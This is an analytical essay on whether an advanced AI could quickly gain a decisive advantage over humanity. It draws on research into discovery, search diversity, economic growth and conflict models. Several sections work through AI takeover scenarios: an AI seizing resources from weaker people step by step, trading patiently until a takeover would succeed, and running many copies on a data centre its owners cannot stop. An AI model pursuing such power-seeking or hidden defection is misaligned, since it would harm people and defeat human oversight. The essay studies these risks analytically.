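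The premise about lists is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Nobody can list every English sentence either, yet a simple program can produce one that no one has ever written. To discover that an engine block can crack a coconut, a robot needs some general knowledge about weight, hardness and shells, and a way to try things out, but it doesn't need that use listed in advance.

An experiment that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell published in 2002 is a more direct counterexample. They let an evolutionary algorithm, which varies designs at random and keeps the best, rewire transistors on a real circuit board until the circuit produced a regular oscillation. Some of the successful circuits used the board's metal tracks as an aerial to pick up a signal from a nearby computer, instead of generating their own. The algorithm had been given no information about radio, but it could find this use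 because it tested its designs on physical hardware, which allowed more than Bird and Layzell had thought of.

Kauffman's own work on innovation is also in tension with the argument. In a 2019 paper with Roger Koppl and others, he modelled technology as people combining objects at random and noticing when the result was useful. In the model, that process alone produced a long period of slow progress followed by an explosion. If random tinkering finds new uses, people mainly contribute by noticing them, and a machine that can measure results can often do that too.

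AI systems have since found new uses for known drugs. In 2025, Gary Peltz's group at Stanford asked Google's AI co-scientist, a system built on language models, for ways to treat liver scarring. It suggested three types of drug that affect gene activity. Two of the three reduced scarring in small pieces of lab-grown liver tissue. One of the effective drugs was vorinostat, which doctors already used to treat a rare lymphoma. Two drugs that Peltz had picked didn't work.

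The research organisation FutureHouse reported a similar result the same year. Its system, Robin, proposed ripasudil, a glaucoma eye drop, as a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin also planned the experiments and analysed the data, while people did the laboratory work. The drug helped retinal cells clear away debris.

Both drugs still had to go through trials in patients for their new uses. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman could also reply that people had chosen the diseases, and that the possible answers to "which known drug treats this?" were already defined. This is a fair point about whether machines can come up with their own goals. It matters less for the argument about rapid dominance, because a system that already has the goal of gaining power only needs to find unexpected ways to achieve it. But we can't tell from a few successes how often such systems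 propose uses that fail, and drugs are a favourable case because chemists have already made and catalogued them.

### Discoveries that depend on earlier ones

Some uses may be out of reach because they depend on discoveries nobody has made yet. Luuk illustrates this with Archimedes, who was probably as brilliant as Leibniz or Einstein but didn't produce the normal distribution, a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem or the theory of relativity. On a path of 1,000 steps from prehistory to relativity, Luuk places Archimedes at about step 150, Leibniz at 600 and Einstein at 950. Archimedes lacked algebraic notation, calculus, a long record of planetary positions and precise measurements of the speed of light. Luuk argues that a superintelligence starting from today's knowledge would face the same constraint.

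Of Luuk's examples, relativity needed measurements that Archimedes couldn't have made by thinking, while Fermat's Last Theorem needed only more mathematics. Archimedes had one lifetime, but a machine that thinks 10,000 times faster would get through a human lifetime of thought in a few days, and could invent the notation and calculus it needed. Luuk accepts that mathematics is an exception, but replies that a theorem gives no control over the physical world until somebody builds something with it. Luuk's argument is therefore strong only where the missing steps are observations rather than ideas.

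A new AI system would also start in a much better position than Archimedes or any living scientist, because it could draw on nearly everything people have published. No person can read more than a tiny fraction of that, so useful combinations of findings may go unnoticed for years. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson found one by reading two sets of medical papers that rarely cited each other. One set reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily. The other described poor blood flow in patients with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers go white and numb in the cold. Swanson suggested treating the syndrome with fish oil, and a small trial published three years later found that it helped some patients.

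Luuk's simulation leaves out this kind of reuse, as he acknowledges, so it may underestimate what a system that draws on published knowledge could do before its first experiment. But that knowledge has gaps, including trade secrets, unreported failed experiments, and the practical skills that manufacturers such as Zeiss depend on.

An agent has to proceed in steps to go beyond what is already implicit in the record. In *Recombinant Search*, Bardhi and Callander (2026) modelled researchers who learn about untried ideas from the results of earlier ones. They found that the best search at the frontier is gradual, entering at most one new field at a time by combining a familiar idea from one field with a new idea from another. Patents, drug discovery and scientific citations show similar patterns.

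Whether rapid dominance is plausible therefore depends partly on the number of steps. If a decisive technology requires six discoveries beyond what has been published, and each takes a two-month experiment that depends on the one before, an agent that chooses every experiment perfectly still needs a year. If the technology requires no new discoveries, the agent may work out the design in an afternoon, and only building it takes time.

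The discovery that uranium atoms can split depended on both reasoning and experimental evidence. In 1934, Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and split some of its atoms, but thought they had made new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested in print that year that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but few physicists took her seriously, and nobody confirmed it until Hahn and Strassmann's work more than four years later. A better reasoner with access to the same journals might have saved most of that time. In 1931, before James Chadwick demonstrated that neutrons exist, the same reasoner would have had no evidence that uranium atoms could split, and would have needed a laboratory to get it.

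## Judging what diversity and exploration add to the search

Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission by accident. They thought neutrons were turning uranium into radium, and were surprised when the product behaved like barium, whose atoms are little more than half as heavy as uranium's. If most major discoveries happen this way, an AI system that reasons far better than people might take almost as long as they do to make the next one.

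### Discoveries nobody was looking for

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* (2011), Alexander Kruel, a blogger sceptical of warnings about AI, compares intelligence to a searchlight for "unknown unknowns", the things people don't know that they don't know. A brighter light reaches further, but the discoveries may also lie further and further apart. Suppose each discovery makes the searcher 50 per cent faster, but the next is twice as far away as the last. If the first takes a year, the second takes 16 months and the third 21. If each is only 20 per cent further away than the last, the second takes about ten months and the third about eight. Kruel sees no good reason to assume that the light's reach grows faster than the distance between discoveries.

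He thinks that intelligence and evolution both depend on "dumb luck" for anything truly new. Noise in the human brain may even help, because a distracted person wanders away from the path that the evidence recommends. In *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* (2012) he adds that important discoveries come from many people exploring unpromising routes at the same time. Benoît Mandelbrot, for example, didn't study fractals so that film studios could generate landscapes with them. Kruel doubts that a single AI with simple, fixed goals would explore so widely. (He also doubts that it could seize the resources it needed.)

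Some of his evidence is weak. He points out that aircraft are still less agile and less energy-efficient than birds and insects, as a sign that intelligence isn't far ahead of evolution. But small fliers have an advantage in physics, and evolution had hundreds of millions of years, while people went from the first powered flight to the Moon in 66. He also asked why no learning algorithm had taught itself chess from nothing but the rules. DeepMind's AlphaZero did that in 2017, within hours, on thousands of specialised chips. (AlphaZero does support him on one point. Its designers added random noise to its choices in practice games so that it would try moves it thought were bad.)

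Luck also seems to matter more for the first discovery of a kind than for later ones. Alexander Fleming noticed penicillin in 1928 because a mould had drifted onto a dish of bacteria. Once scientists knew that microbes could make antibiotics, they could search for more of them deliberately. Selman Waksman's laboratory tested thousands of soil microbes and in 1943 found streptomycin, the first effective antibiotic for tuberculosis.

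### Whether noise helps a search

Yudkowsky had already argued in *Worse Than Random* (2008) that randomness does not in itself improve a search. He imagines a lock that opens to a sequence of four numbers, each with 20 possible values, which gives 160,000 combinations. Someone who keeps entering 0-0-0-0 will almost certainly never open it, while someone who enters random combinations will need 160,000 tries on average. Random entry does better only because the person repeating 0-0-0-0 ignores the fact that a combination that has failed once will fail again. Someone who uses that fact fully tries each combination in order, without repeats, and needs only about 80,000 tries on average.

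The same reasoning applies to noise inside a learning system. Yudkowsky describes a program that sees 70 blue cards and 30 red ones but predicts blue with 90 per cent probability, because its training rule adjusts too far after each card. The programmer mixes in random cards, half blue and half red, until the predicted probability falls to 70 per cent. The noise partly cancels the error, but it may also hide a real pattern, such as seven blue cards followed by three red ones, so correcting the training rule would be better.

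Choosing at random between two options gives, on average, a result between the two, so it can't beat the better one. Yudkowsky concludes that anyone who knows why a random method beats another can usually use that knowledge to design a non-random method that is at least as good. He makes an exception for intelligent opponents, since nobody can outguess a player who chooses at random in rock-paper-scissors. He also accepts that working out the best method can take more effort than it saves. In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* he acknowledges that most machine-learning researchers see nothing strange in randomness improving an algorithm.

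Finding a method that doesn't rely on randomness can take decades. In the 1970s, mathematicians discovered fast random tests for whether a number is prime, and users can make the chance of error as small as they like. Mathematicians didn't find a non-random test that was provably fast for every number until 2002, and most software still uses random tests because they are quicker.

Yudkowsky's examples also show when Kruel could be right. With no clues about a lock's combination, the best possible search is only twice as fast as a random one, so a superintelligence would gain almost nothing. In another of his examples, a dial lock accepts any number within two of the correct one. Someone who knows this can try every fifth number, which cuts the work for a three-number combination by a factor of 125. Intelligence therefore helps much more when there are clues to which untried options are valuable.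 Clues to Swanson's fish-oil treatment were scattered across the medical literature, but nothing in print before 1928 pointed to Fleming's mould in particular.

### When a trial pays for itself

An agent doesn't have to be distracted to try something unpromising. Suppose a machine earns 1 unit per period in its known use. An untried use has a 10 per cent chance of earning 3 per period and otherwise earns nothing, and one period is long enough to find out which. If n periods remain, the known use earns n in total. Trying the new use once and then keeping the better of the two earns, on average,

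0.1 × 3n + 0.9 × (n − 1) = 1.2n − 0.9

The trial raises the expected total only if more than 4.5 periods are left. With five left, it raises the total from 5 to 5.1, and with a hundred left, from 100 to 119.1.

An agent that always chose the option that looked best for the current period would never run the trial, because the new use earns only 0.3 on average in that period. Someone who tried the new use by accident could do better than this agent, as Kruel suggests. But an agent that does the calculation does better still, because it also knows when to stop exploring.

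If the chance that the new use works is p instead of 10 per cent, the trial pays when

n > (1 − p) / 2p

| Chance that the new use works | Periods that must remain |
|---|---|
| 1% | more than 49.5 |
| 10% | more than 4.5 |
| 30% | more than 1.2 |

Greater intelligence helps mainly by finding options with a higher p, the chance that an untried idea works. An agent whose untried ideas work 30 per cent of the time can gain from exploring even with only two periods left. But a failed trial loses a whole period's output, so an AI that needs this income to rent its computers may have to refuse a bet that is good on average.

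### Ten attempts, or one attempt ten times

Suppose ten laboratories each have a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem. If they take independent approaches, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9^10 = 65 per cent

Suppose ten laboratories each have a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem. If they use different approaches that succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one laboratory succeeds is about 65 per cent. If all ten use the same approach, and it works for everyone or for no one, the chance is only 10 per cent. The average number of successful laboratories is one in both cases, but with a shared approach all ten succeed together, and nine of those successes add nothing.

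Better judgement can make up for some of this. One approach with a 30 per cent chance of success is equivalent to about 3.4 independent approaches with a 10 per cent chance each. With ten independent approaches at 30 per cent each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 97 per cent, so an agent with both good judgement and varied approaches does best.

Yudkowsky wrote that natural selection gets its power from selection, not from random mutation. A commenter replied that, similarly, "the power of the internal combustion engine comes from the fuel part". Selection also needs variation, because it does nothing if all the candidates are the same.

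Lu Hong and Scott Page gave the best-known mathematical argument for variety in *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004). In their model, solvers take turns improving a solution until nobody can improve it further. Each solver has a fixed method, and Hong and Page make four main assumptions:

- No solver ever makes the solution worse.
- No single solver can reach the best solution from every starting point.
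- Wherever the group gets stuck short of the best solution, somebody in the wider population could improve on it.
- One type of solver is better on average than all the others.

Hong and Page (2004) proved that, if the population is large enough, a big enough random group of solvers will beat a group of the same size containing the individually best solvers. In a huge population, the best solvers are all copies of the single best type, so they all get stuck in the same places. A large random group contains every type, so somebody can always make the next improvement.

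For example, suppose solver A can reach the best solution from eight of ten starting points, B can reach it from the first five, and C from the last five. A solver that can't reach it leaves the starting point unchanged. A group of A's, however large, succeeds 80 per cent of the time, while B and C together always succeed.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson replied in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is trivial and has almost nothing to do with human groups. The theorem nearly assumes its conclusion, because the random group wins by being large enough to contain every useful solver, including the best one. It therefore can't show that a varied group of weaker people beats a group of able people who differ from one another, as real experts do.

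Hong and Page also ran simulations, in which ten random solvers averaged about 94.5 points out of 100 and the ten best averaged about 92.6. But the values of the solutions were random, so a solver who did well on one problem had no skill that carried over to the next. When Patrick Grim and colleagues (2019) gave neighbouring solutions similar values, so that skill did carry over, groups of the best solvers could do better than random groups.

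Thompson's objections are good reasons not to apply the theorem to committees of people, but they are weaker against applying it to AI. The theorem assumes that the top performers are all identical, which is the assumption that fits people worst but describes a company running many copies of its best model fairly well.

### Searching for novelty

In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley used an evolutionary algorithm to design small neural networks that steered a simulated robot through a maze. The usual version of the algorithm kept the networks whose robots finished closest to the exit. To build variety into the search, they used *novelty search*, which ignored the exit and kept the networks whose robots finished far from where earlier robots had finished.

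The harder of the two mazes had dead ends close to the exit, so a robot had to move away from the exit before it could reach it. Direct optimisation, which aimed for the exit, solved this maze in 3 of 40 runs, while novelty search solved it in 39 of 40. Choosing networks at random solved it in 4 of 40, so direct optimisation did no better than chance.

Direct optimisation failed because distance to the exit was a bad measure of progress. The experiment shows that searching for novelty can work well when nobody knows which intermediate steps lead to the goal. Stanley and Lehman think the steps to an ambitious invention are normally unknown. The people who developed vacuum tubes, for example, weren't trying to build a computer. But a person looking at a plan of the maze would have found the route at once, so the experiment doesn't show that exploring without a goal beats intelligent planning.

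Novelty search needs limits on what counts as new. When Lehman and Stanley removed part of a maze's outer wall, robots could always do something new by wandering further into empty space, and the method rarely found the exit.

Later systems combined novelty with quality. MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, divides designs into many categories and keeps the best one found in each. A walking robot's controllers might be sorted by how much each leg is used, so that a slow but unusual gait is kept and can lead to something better. Go-Explore (2021), by Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues, records the places it has reached in a video game, returns to the promising ones and explores from there. It far outscored earlier programs at Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which random play almost never earns a point. AlphaEvolve, which found Google's better scheduling rule,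 also keeps a varied collection of programs for its language models to improve. Engineers have thus deliberately built into these systems much of what Kruel attributed to distraction.

### The collective brain

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people owe their achievements mainly to a "collective brain", the knowledge that many people build up and pass on, and much less to individual cleverness. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition. In 1861, after crossing Australia from south to north, Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran short of food at Cooper Creek in the interior.

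The local Yandruwandha people gave Burke, Wills and King fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern, until Burke drove them off with gunfire. The three men then gathered nardoo themselves. They ate large amounts every day and grew steadily weaker, probably in part because raw nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The Yandruwandha prepared it in ways that made it safer. Burke and Wills died around the end of June. King went to live with the Yandruwandha, who fed him until a rescue party arrived in September.

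Wills was a trained surveyor and scientific observer. The Yandruwandha knew nothing of enzymes, but they had a method that earlier generations had found and passed on. The case is good evidence that inherited knowledge is valuable, but it isn't evidence that intelligence is worth little when both sides have the same information. An AI system would start with far more recorded knowledge than Burke and Wills had, though it might lack methods nobody had written down.

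Henrich's 2004 model shows why the number of people might matter. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, but a few improve on the original by luck or experiment. The average change in skill per generation is

change = −a + b(0.577 + ln N)

Skill grows only if the number of learners, N, is above e^(a/b − 0.577), where a is how far a typical copy falls short and b is how widely the copies vary. If a is seven times b, a population needs about 616 learners to keep its skill. For a harder craft, where a is nine times b, it needs about 4,550.

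Henrich applied this to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from the Australian mainland more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, its roughly 4,000 inhabitants had a much simpler set of tools than mainlanders did. Archaeologists have found that the Tasmanians had stopped making bone tools and eating most kinds of fish several thousand years earlier. Henrich argues that the population was too small to preserve difficult skills.

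Other researchers dispute this. Dwight Read argued in 2006 that simpler tools suited Tasmanian life, and some of the mainland's technology may have appeared only after the separation, so Tasmanians never had it to lose. Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016) concluded that the wider evidence doesn't support population size as an explanation for cultural complexity. Henrich and others replied that many of the negative studies had counted the wrong population, because people also learn from neighbouring groups. Laboratory experiments give the idea some support. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) had groups of 2 to 16 people make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets, and the larger groups were better at preserving and improving the designs. These experiments show that group size can have this effect, but not that it explains what happened in Tasmania.

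An AI program can copy another program's knowledge perfectly, so in the model a falls to zero and even a small group loses nothing. Progress then depends on b and the logarithm of N, so going from a thousand learners to a million not quite doubles the progress per generation. N counts only learners who vary independently, so a million copies that all make the same attempt add no more than one copy would.

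In a 2016 experiment, Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd found that groups whose members had only partial contact with one another developed more varied and more complex solutions than groups in which everybody could see everybody else's work. Copies of an AI that instantly share every result might similarly settle on one approach too soon, unless somebody designs them not to.

### Whether copies count as separate minds

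Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how similar AI models' answers are to open-ended requests, such as writing a slogan or a metaphor. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 requests and converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Two answers with the same meaning have a similarity close to 1. The average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases.

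Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family wrote exactly the same motto for a page about success and wealth. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most answers compared it to a river and a smaller group to a weaver. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may therefore add less variety than people expect.

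Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) showed in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores exaggerate the sameness. Answers to unrelated requests score only about 0.11, which makes 0.8 look remarkable. But two answers to the same request score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, because they share a topic and a style. Between 20 and 32 per cent of such pairs score above 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61 per cent of all pairs scored above 0.8, which is two to three times the share that different ideas would produce, so some real sameness remains.

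When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for 750 metaphors about time, about 80 per cent of the answers mentioned a river. Nobody knows whether people would mention it less often, since the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that AI had written most of them.

The 750 answers contained 37 different comparisons, and for a search that number matters more than the share that were rivers. An agent that can recognise duplicates needs to test each idea only once, so repetition wastes computing power but not laboratory time. Repetition is a more serious problem if the model never produces the idea that works, however often it tries.

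### Comparing AI proposals with later research

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied variety in research ideas. They gave AI models the literature through 2025 in four areas of computer science and had them write research proposals. They compared more than 90,000 proposals with the papers that human researchers published in 2026. To set a human standard, they also measured how well those papers matched one another.

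The AI proposals reached about 26 per cent of the human standard for citing the same literature and 18 per cent for having the same ideas. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals brought only small gains, which then levelled off. The models chose the same problems as people much more often than the same solutions. In two cases that Zhong and colleagues describe, the human researchers changed a trained network, while an AI proposal for the same problem left the network unchanged and added components around it.

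The way the models received their task greatly affected how varied their proposals were. The table gives variety scores for proposals about machine learning systems, where 100 would mean that no proposal overlapped with its closest neighbours.

| Author | Free choice of topic | Assigned topics and access to earlier proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 17 | 53 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 35 | 72 |
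| Qwen3.8-27B | 32 | 78 |
| K2 Horizon | 49 | 85 |
| Human researchers | 85 | – |

Copies of a model repeated one another heavily when they chose their own topics, but copies of K2 Horizon came within half a point of the human researchers when they were assigned topics. So copies of one model can explore many directions if something steers them apart, as different interests and careers do for people.

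The extra variety didn't bring the proposals much closer to what people went on to do. To check whether the models had found good ideas that people had missed, eleven reviewers scored 192 AI proposals and human papers without knowing which were which. They rated the expected success of the human papers at 71 out of 100 and that of the AI proposals at 50. AI proposals that matched no human paper scored lowest, at 47.

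The comparison favoured people in some ways. Researchers tend to publish projects that worked, whereas nobody had yet tried the AI proposals. The reviewers also correctly suspected AI authorship in 86 per cent of their reviews of AI proposals, which may have lowered the scores they gave. Zhong and colleagues mostly tested small or inexpensive models, so the strongest systems of late 2026 might do much better.

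### Restoring variety

Training models on human preferences is one cause of sameness in their answers. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), raters tend to prefer familiar, typical text, so training on their ratings makes unusual answers rarer. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) reports that even leading models remain much less varied than people, especially after extensive training of this kind.

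In *verbalized sampling*, the user asks a model for several answers with a probability for each, then picks among them according to those probabilities. This isn't clearly better than simply asking for many answers. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o covered 93 per cent of the possible answers when asked for up to 100, and 87 per cent when also asked for probabilities. A smaller model covered 92 per cent without probabilities and 94 per cent with them.

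*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes other methods, including training a model to give several different answers at once and putting random strings of characters into the prompt. The random strings suggest that noise can help a little, although Yudkowsky could fairly answer that they help only because the model was repeating itself, like someone who keeps entering 0-0-0-0 on a combination lock.

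More varied wording doesn't always mean more ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, and one measure of variety more than tripled. But the effective number of distinct ideas per topic, which gives less weight to rare ideas, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

Forcing a model away from its top answer may also produce worse answers. Suppose its best approach has a 10 per cent chance of working and each of ten alternatives has a 3 per cent chance. Trying all ten gives a 26 per cent chance of at least one success, but uses ten tests instead of one. An agent with plenty of laboratories would make that trade if it needed a success soon. An agent that can run only one test should use its best idea, so variety is most useful to those who already have the resources to try many things. At the start, the rest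 of the world is more likely to have those resources than a single new AI system.

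## Testing whether an early lead wins more resources

An agent that starts with few resources can still reach dominance if it gains more of them faster than everyone else does. The time it needs depends on how far behind it starts and on how fast both sides grow:

years to parity = ln(W/A) / ln(g/h)

The agent starts with resources A, and everyone else starts with resources W. Each year, the agent's resources grow by a factor of g and everyone else's by a factor of h.

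Suppose an agent has 0.1 per cent of the world's resources, so everyone else combined has 999 times as much. If the agent doubles its resources every year while everyone else's grow by 5 per cent, it catches up in about 10.7 years. If its resources grow tenfold every year, it catches up in about 3.1 years.

| Agent's growth | Others grow 5% a year | Others grow 50% a year | Others double every year |
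|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 10.7 years | 24 years | never |
| Grows tenfold every year | 3.1 years | 3.6 years | 4.3 years |

The starting share matters less than the growth rates. An agent that started with a millionth of the world's resources instead of a thousandth would take only twice as long to own as much as everyone else combined. But the formula assumes steady growth, which gets harder as the agent gets bigger. In the year before it caught up, an agent that doubles every year would have to add about half as much as everyone else owns. It could buy its first thousand chips from existing suppliers, but nobody would have enough to sell it in that final year.

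Growth this fast does happen for a while. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). At an annual rate, that is $68 billion, or roughly 0.06 per cent of world output. Quarterly growth had slowed from 144 per cent to 47 per cent, which would still multiply revenue almost fivefold in a year. The money came from customers who chose to pay, and the company spent all of it and made an operating loss. An AI in open conflict with its customers and suppliers couldn't grow like this.

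### Whether one agent can keep its lead

Hanson and Yudkowsky mostly disagreed about what the rest of the world would be doing while an early leader gained capability. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky's prediction of "a fast, local increase in capability", which he expected to take weeks or hours. Hanson (2008), in *Total Tech Wars*, objected that people can describe any new technology as a race that one side must win, and that expecting such a fight helps bring it about. He accepted that machines might make the world economy grow very quickly, but he wanted a reason to think that one team would get most of the growth.

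Yudkowsky's reason was that an AI might find large resources that were easy to acquire. He imagined one running on a thousand processors, with a list of improvements to itself that would take fifty years to carry out. If it found work that paid for 10,000 times as much computing power, and this made it only ten times as fast, it would finish the list in five years. Every later improvement would also benefit from the extra hardware.

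Hanson replied that most of the progress any team relies on comes from outside it. If a team produces 1 per cent of the progress it uses, making the team 50 per cent more productive speeds up its progress by only 0.5 per cent. Yudkowsky used the same arithmetic to explain why companies don't pull far ahead of the rest of the world. He thought an AI that did most of its own research would be different. If it produced 80 per cent of the progress it used, the same improvement would speed up its progress by 40 per cent.

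A lead also shrinks when rivals learn how the leader got it. In a live 2011 debate, Hanson pointed out that software companies move to Silicon Valley even though they know departing employees will take secrets with them, because the companies learn as much from people who leave other companies. A team with thirty insights that its rivals lack may have only a small overall lead if the rivals have thirty that it lacks. Yudkowsky answered that organisations can keep secrets if they spend enough on it, as America's National Security Agency does. The two agreed that a team is more likely to get far ahead if success depends on one big insight rather than many small ones.

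Even a lead that rivals can't copy may take a long time to win a market. Yudkowsky mentioned an argument by Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, that whoever sold simulated human workers that ran 10 per cent faster would soon control the whole market. But he also recalled a study, probably by the consultancy McKinsey, in which some factories were five times as productive as others, yet the worst took ten years to go out of business. He conceded that a lead may win slowly "in real life", though only because markets are inefficient.

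Hanson also argued from history that being first has come to matter less. When farming spread into Europe, the incoming farmers contributed perhaps 20 to 50 per cent of the later population. But he estimated that starting the Industrial Revolution raised Western Europe's share of the world's descendants by a factor of less than 2.5. He thought the industrial pioneers displaced fewer people because others could learn from and trade with them. But counting descendants is a strange way to measure power. By 1914, European states and their former colonies controlled most of the world's land. Hanson's stronger point is that no single country, not even Britain, took over the world.

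So far, AI development looks more like Hanson's picture. On TasteVal, the test of research skill, the uncertainty ranges for the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overlap. But Yudkowsky expected this to change when an AI could do AI research without people, and that hasn't happened yet. He also thought a single discovery might open a huge gap between teams that had shared everything until then. Years of close competition would be weak evidence against that.

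### Paying for the first step

Kruel argued in *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* that if self-improvement takes resources, an AI has to acquire them with the abilities it has before it improves. Unless it had advanced nanotechnology, it would depend on chip makers and the whole economy that supports them. It would also need many people's help, and Kruel expected them to ask questions and get suspicious.

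The objection rules out a sudden jump, but an agent might still grow in small steps, each of which pays for the next. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled when this works. He ranks people by strength from 0 to 1 and assumes that anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. An AI starts with no strength and has to buy it. It takes from the weakest people first and uses the proceeds to become strong enough to take from the next. If F(y) is the total held by people weaker than y, and c(y) is the cost of reaching strength y, the AI can keep going only if

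F(y) > c(a little more than y)

all the way up.

Two invented cases show how the resources needed to gain strength can limit how much an AI takes. Suppose people have 1 unit of resources in total, shared equally, and the AI must spend 2y² units to reach strength y. The AI does best by stopping at y = 0.25, when it has taken a quarter of everything and spent half of that on strength. Taking from the next person would use more resources than that person has. If reaching strength y required only 0.5y² units, the AI would take everything.

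Now suppose that stronger people own more, so that F(y) = y², and that reaching strength y takes y/2 units of resources. Taking everything would bring in 1 unit and use 0.5, a net gain of 0.5. But the AI can't get started, because by y = 0.25 it would have collected only about 0.06 units and needed 0.125. This is a numerical example of Kruel's problem. The AI could get through the early stage only if it started with at least a sixteenth of what everybody else had.

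The model leaves out one of people's main defences, forming alliances, so each person faces the AI alone. If everyone united after the first theft, the AI would have to be stronger than all of them together before it took anything. The model also assumes that once the AI has spent resources on strength, using that strength takes no more resources.

Gans also gives a reason why an AI might not seek power. He assumes that it can become stronger only by creating a separate AI that specialises in gaining power. The new AI would be stronger than its maker and have a different goal, so it might take the maker's resources too. An AI built to make paperclips would foresee this and refuse to create it, much as people might. Gans acknowledges that the result no longer holds if an AI can improve itself and keep its original goals. It would also fail if the AI could run more copies of itself.

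### When trade stops paying

An AI that can't yet seize resources can still earn them by trading. Hanson hoped that trade would keep the peace, since most conflicts in modern societies take place within a system of property and law. Yudkowsky replied that if sharing technology and trading is worth 10 to an AI and taking over is worth 1,000, an AI with no concern for people will choose to take over.

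His figures assume that the attempt succeeds. If failure leaves the AI with nothing, it should prefer the attempt whenever its chance of success is above 1 per cent. But if trading for a few years would raise that chance from 5 per cent to 50, a patient AI would trade for now. A long period of peaceful trade is therefore poor evidence of what an AI would do once it was stronger.

Economists sometimes answer that both sides gain from trade even when one is better at everything. Yudkowsky gives an example in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). Two countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, the more productive country needs 26 hours and the other needs 50. If the more productive country trades 30 of its buns for 15 hot dogs, it needs only 25 hours and the other needs 45.

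The calculation shows that trading beats ignoring the other country, but not that it beats taking the other country's land. When cars replaced horses, the work of many horses was no longer worth the cost of their hay, and their owners stopped keeping them. Yudkowsky's argument is sound for an AI that can already take what it likes. A weaker one may lose far more than it gains by taking things, as in the first of the two invented cases.

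### Many copies at human level

Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that an AI wouldn't have to be superintelligent to be dangerous. Because training an advanced model takes far more computing power than running it, he estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. That is more workers than almost any country has, and they could all be pursuing the same goal. He thought that if the copies turned against people, they could earn money, acquire more hardware and recruit human help.

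Each copy is only as capable as a person, so the advantage comes from enormous computing power. Karnofsky's argument therefore applies mainly to a system that controls something like the data centre where it was trained. His estimate also predates models that reason at length before answering, which can greatly increase the computing power each copy needs.

A system could use such a data centre without owning it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, list resources, delegated authority and coordination with others among the things that effective power depends on besides cognitive ability. A company might let an AI manage its computers because the AI does it well. The AI would then start with much more than 0.1 per cent of the world's computing power, and would keep it for as long as the owners allowed it or couldn't stop it.

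### Winning against a larger side

Bostrom defines a *decisive strategic advantage* as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, specifies that the leader must have an effective answer to every move its opponents could make. Bostrom thought that the faster AI improved, the more likely a single project was to gain this advantage, because a rival a few months behind might have no time to catch up.

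Whoever has such an advantage may not use it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't take over the world. Perhaps a four-year lead in one weapon wasn't decisive, or perhaps American leaders didn't want to exploit it. Bostrom argued that an AI might have fewer reasons to hold back, since it might not have the moral doubts, internal disagreements or aversion to risk that restrain people.

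If it came to open conflict, numbers would matter a great deal. In 1916 the engineer Frederick Lanchester modelled a battle in which every fighter can shoot at any enemy. A larger side has more people shooting, and each of its members is less likely to be the one who gets hit. Its strength therefore rises with the square of its size:

strength = effectiveness of each fighter × (number of fighters)²

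Under this *square law*, a side outnumbered ten to one needs fighters each a hundred times as effective to be evenly matched. A side outnumbered a thousand to one needs fighters each a million times as effective. In chess, Leela has beaten grandmasters with about three-quarters of their material, a far smaller handicap.

The law fails when the larger side can't use all its forces at once. If the larger side arrives in ten separate groups, each the same size as the smaller side, the smaller side needs only a tenfold advantage in effectiveness. The same is true in a narrow pass where fighters meet one at a time, or when both sides fire blindly into an area. The law also assumes that everyone fights to the end. In real wars people surrender, run away or change sides, often long before the numbers would decide the outcome.

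Takahashi argues that a slight edge in predicting what opponents will do isn't enough for a more intelligent side to make up for being outnumbered, even among agents with comparable resources. Prediction often gets harder much faster than computers get better. If each further hour of foresight doubles the work, 10 per cent more computing power extends the forecast by about eight minutes. A useful forecast must also reach further ahead than the time the opponent takes to react and the time the predictor's own messages take to arrive.

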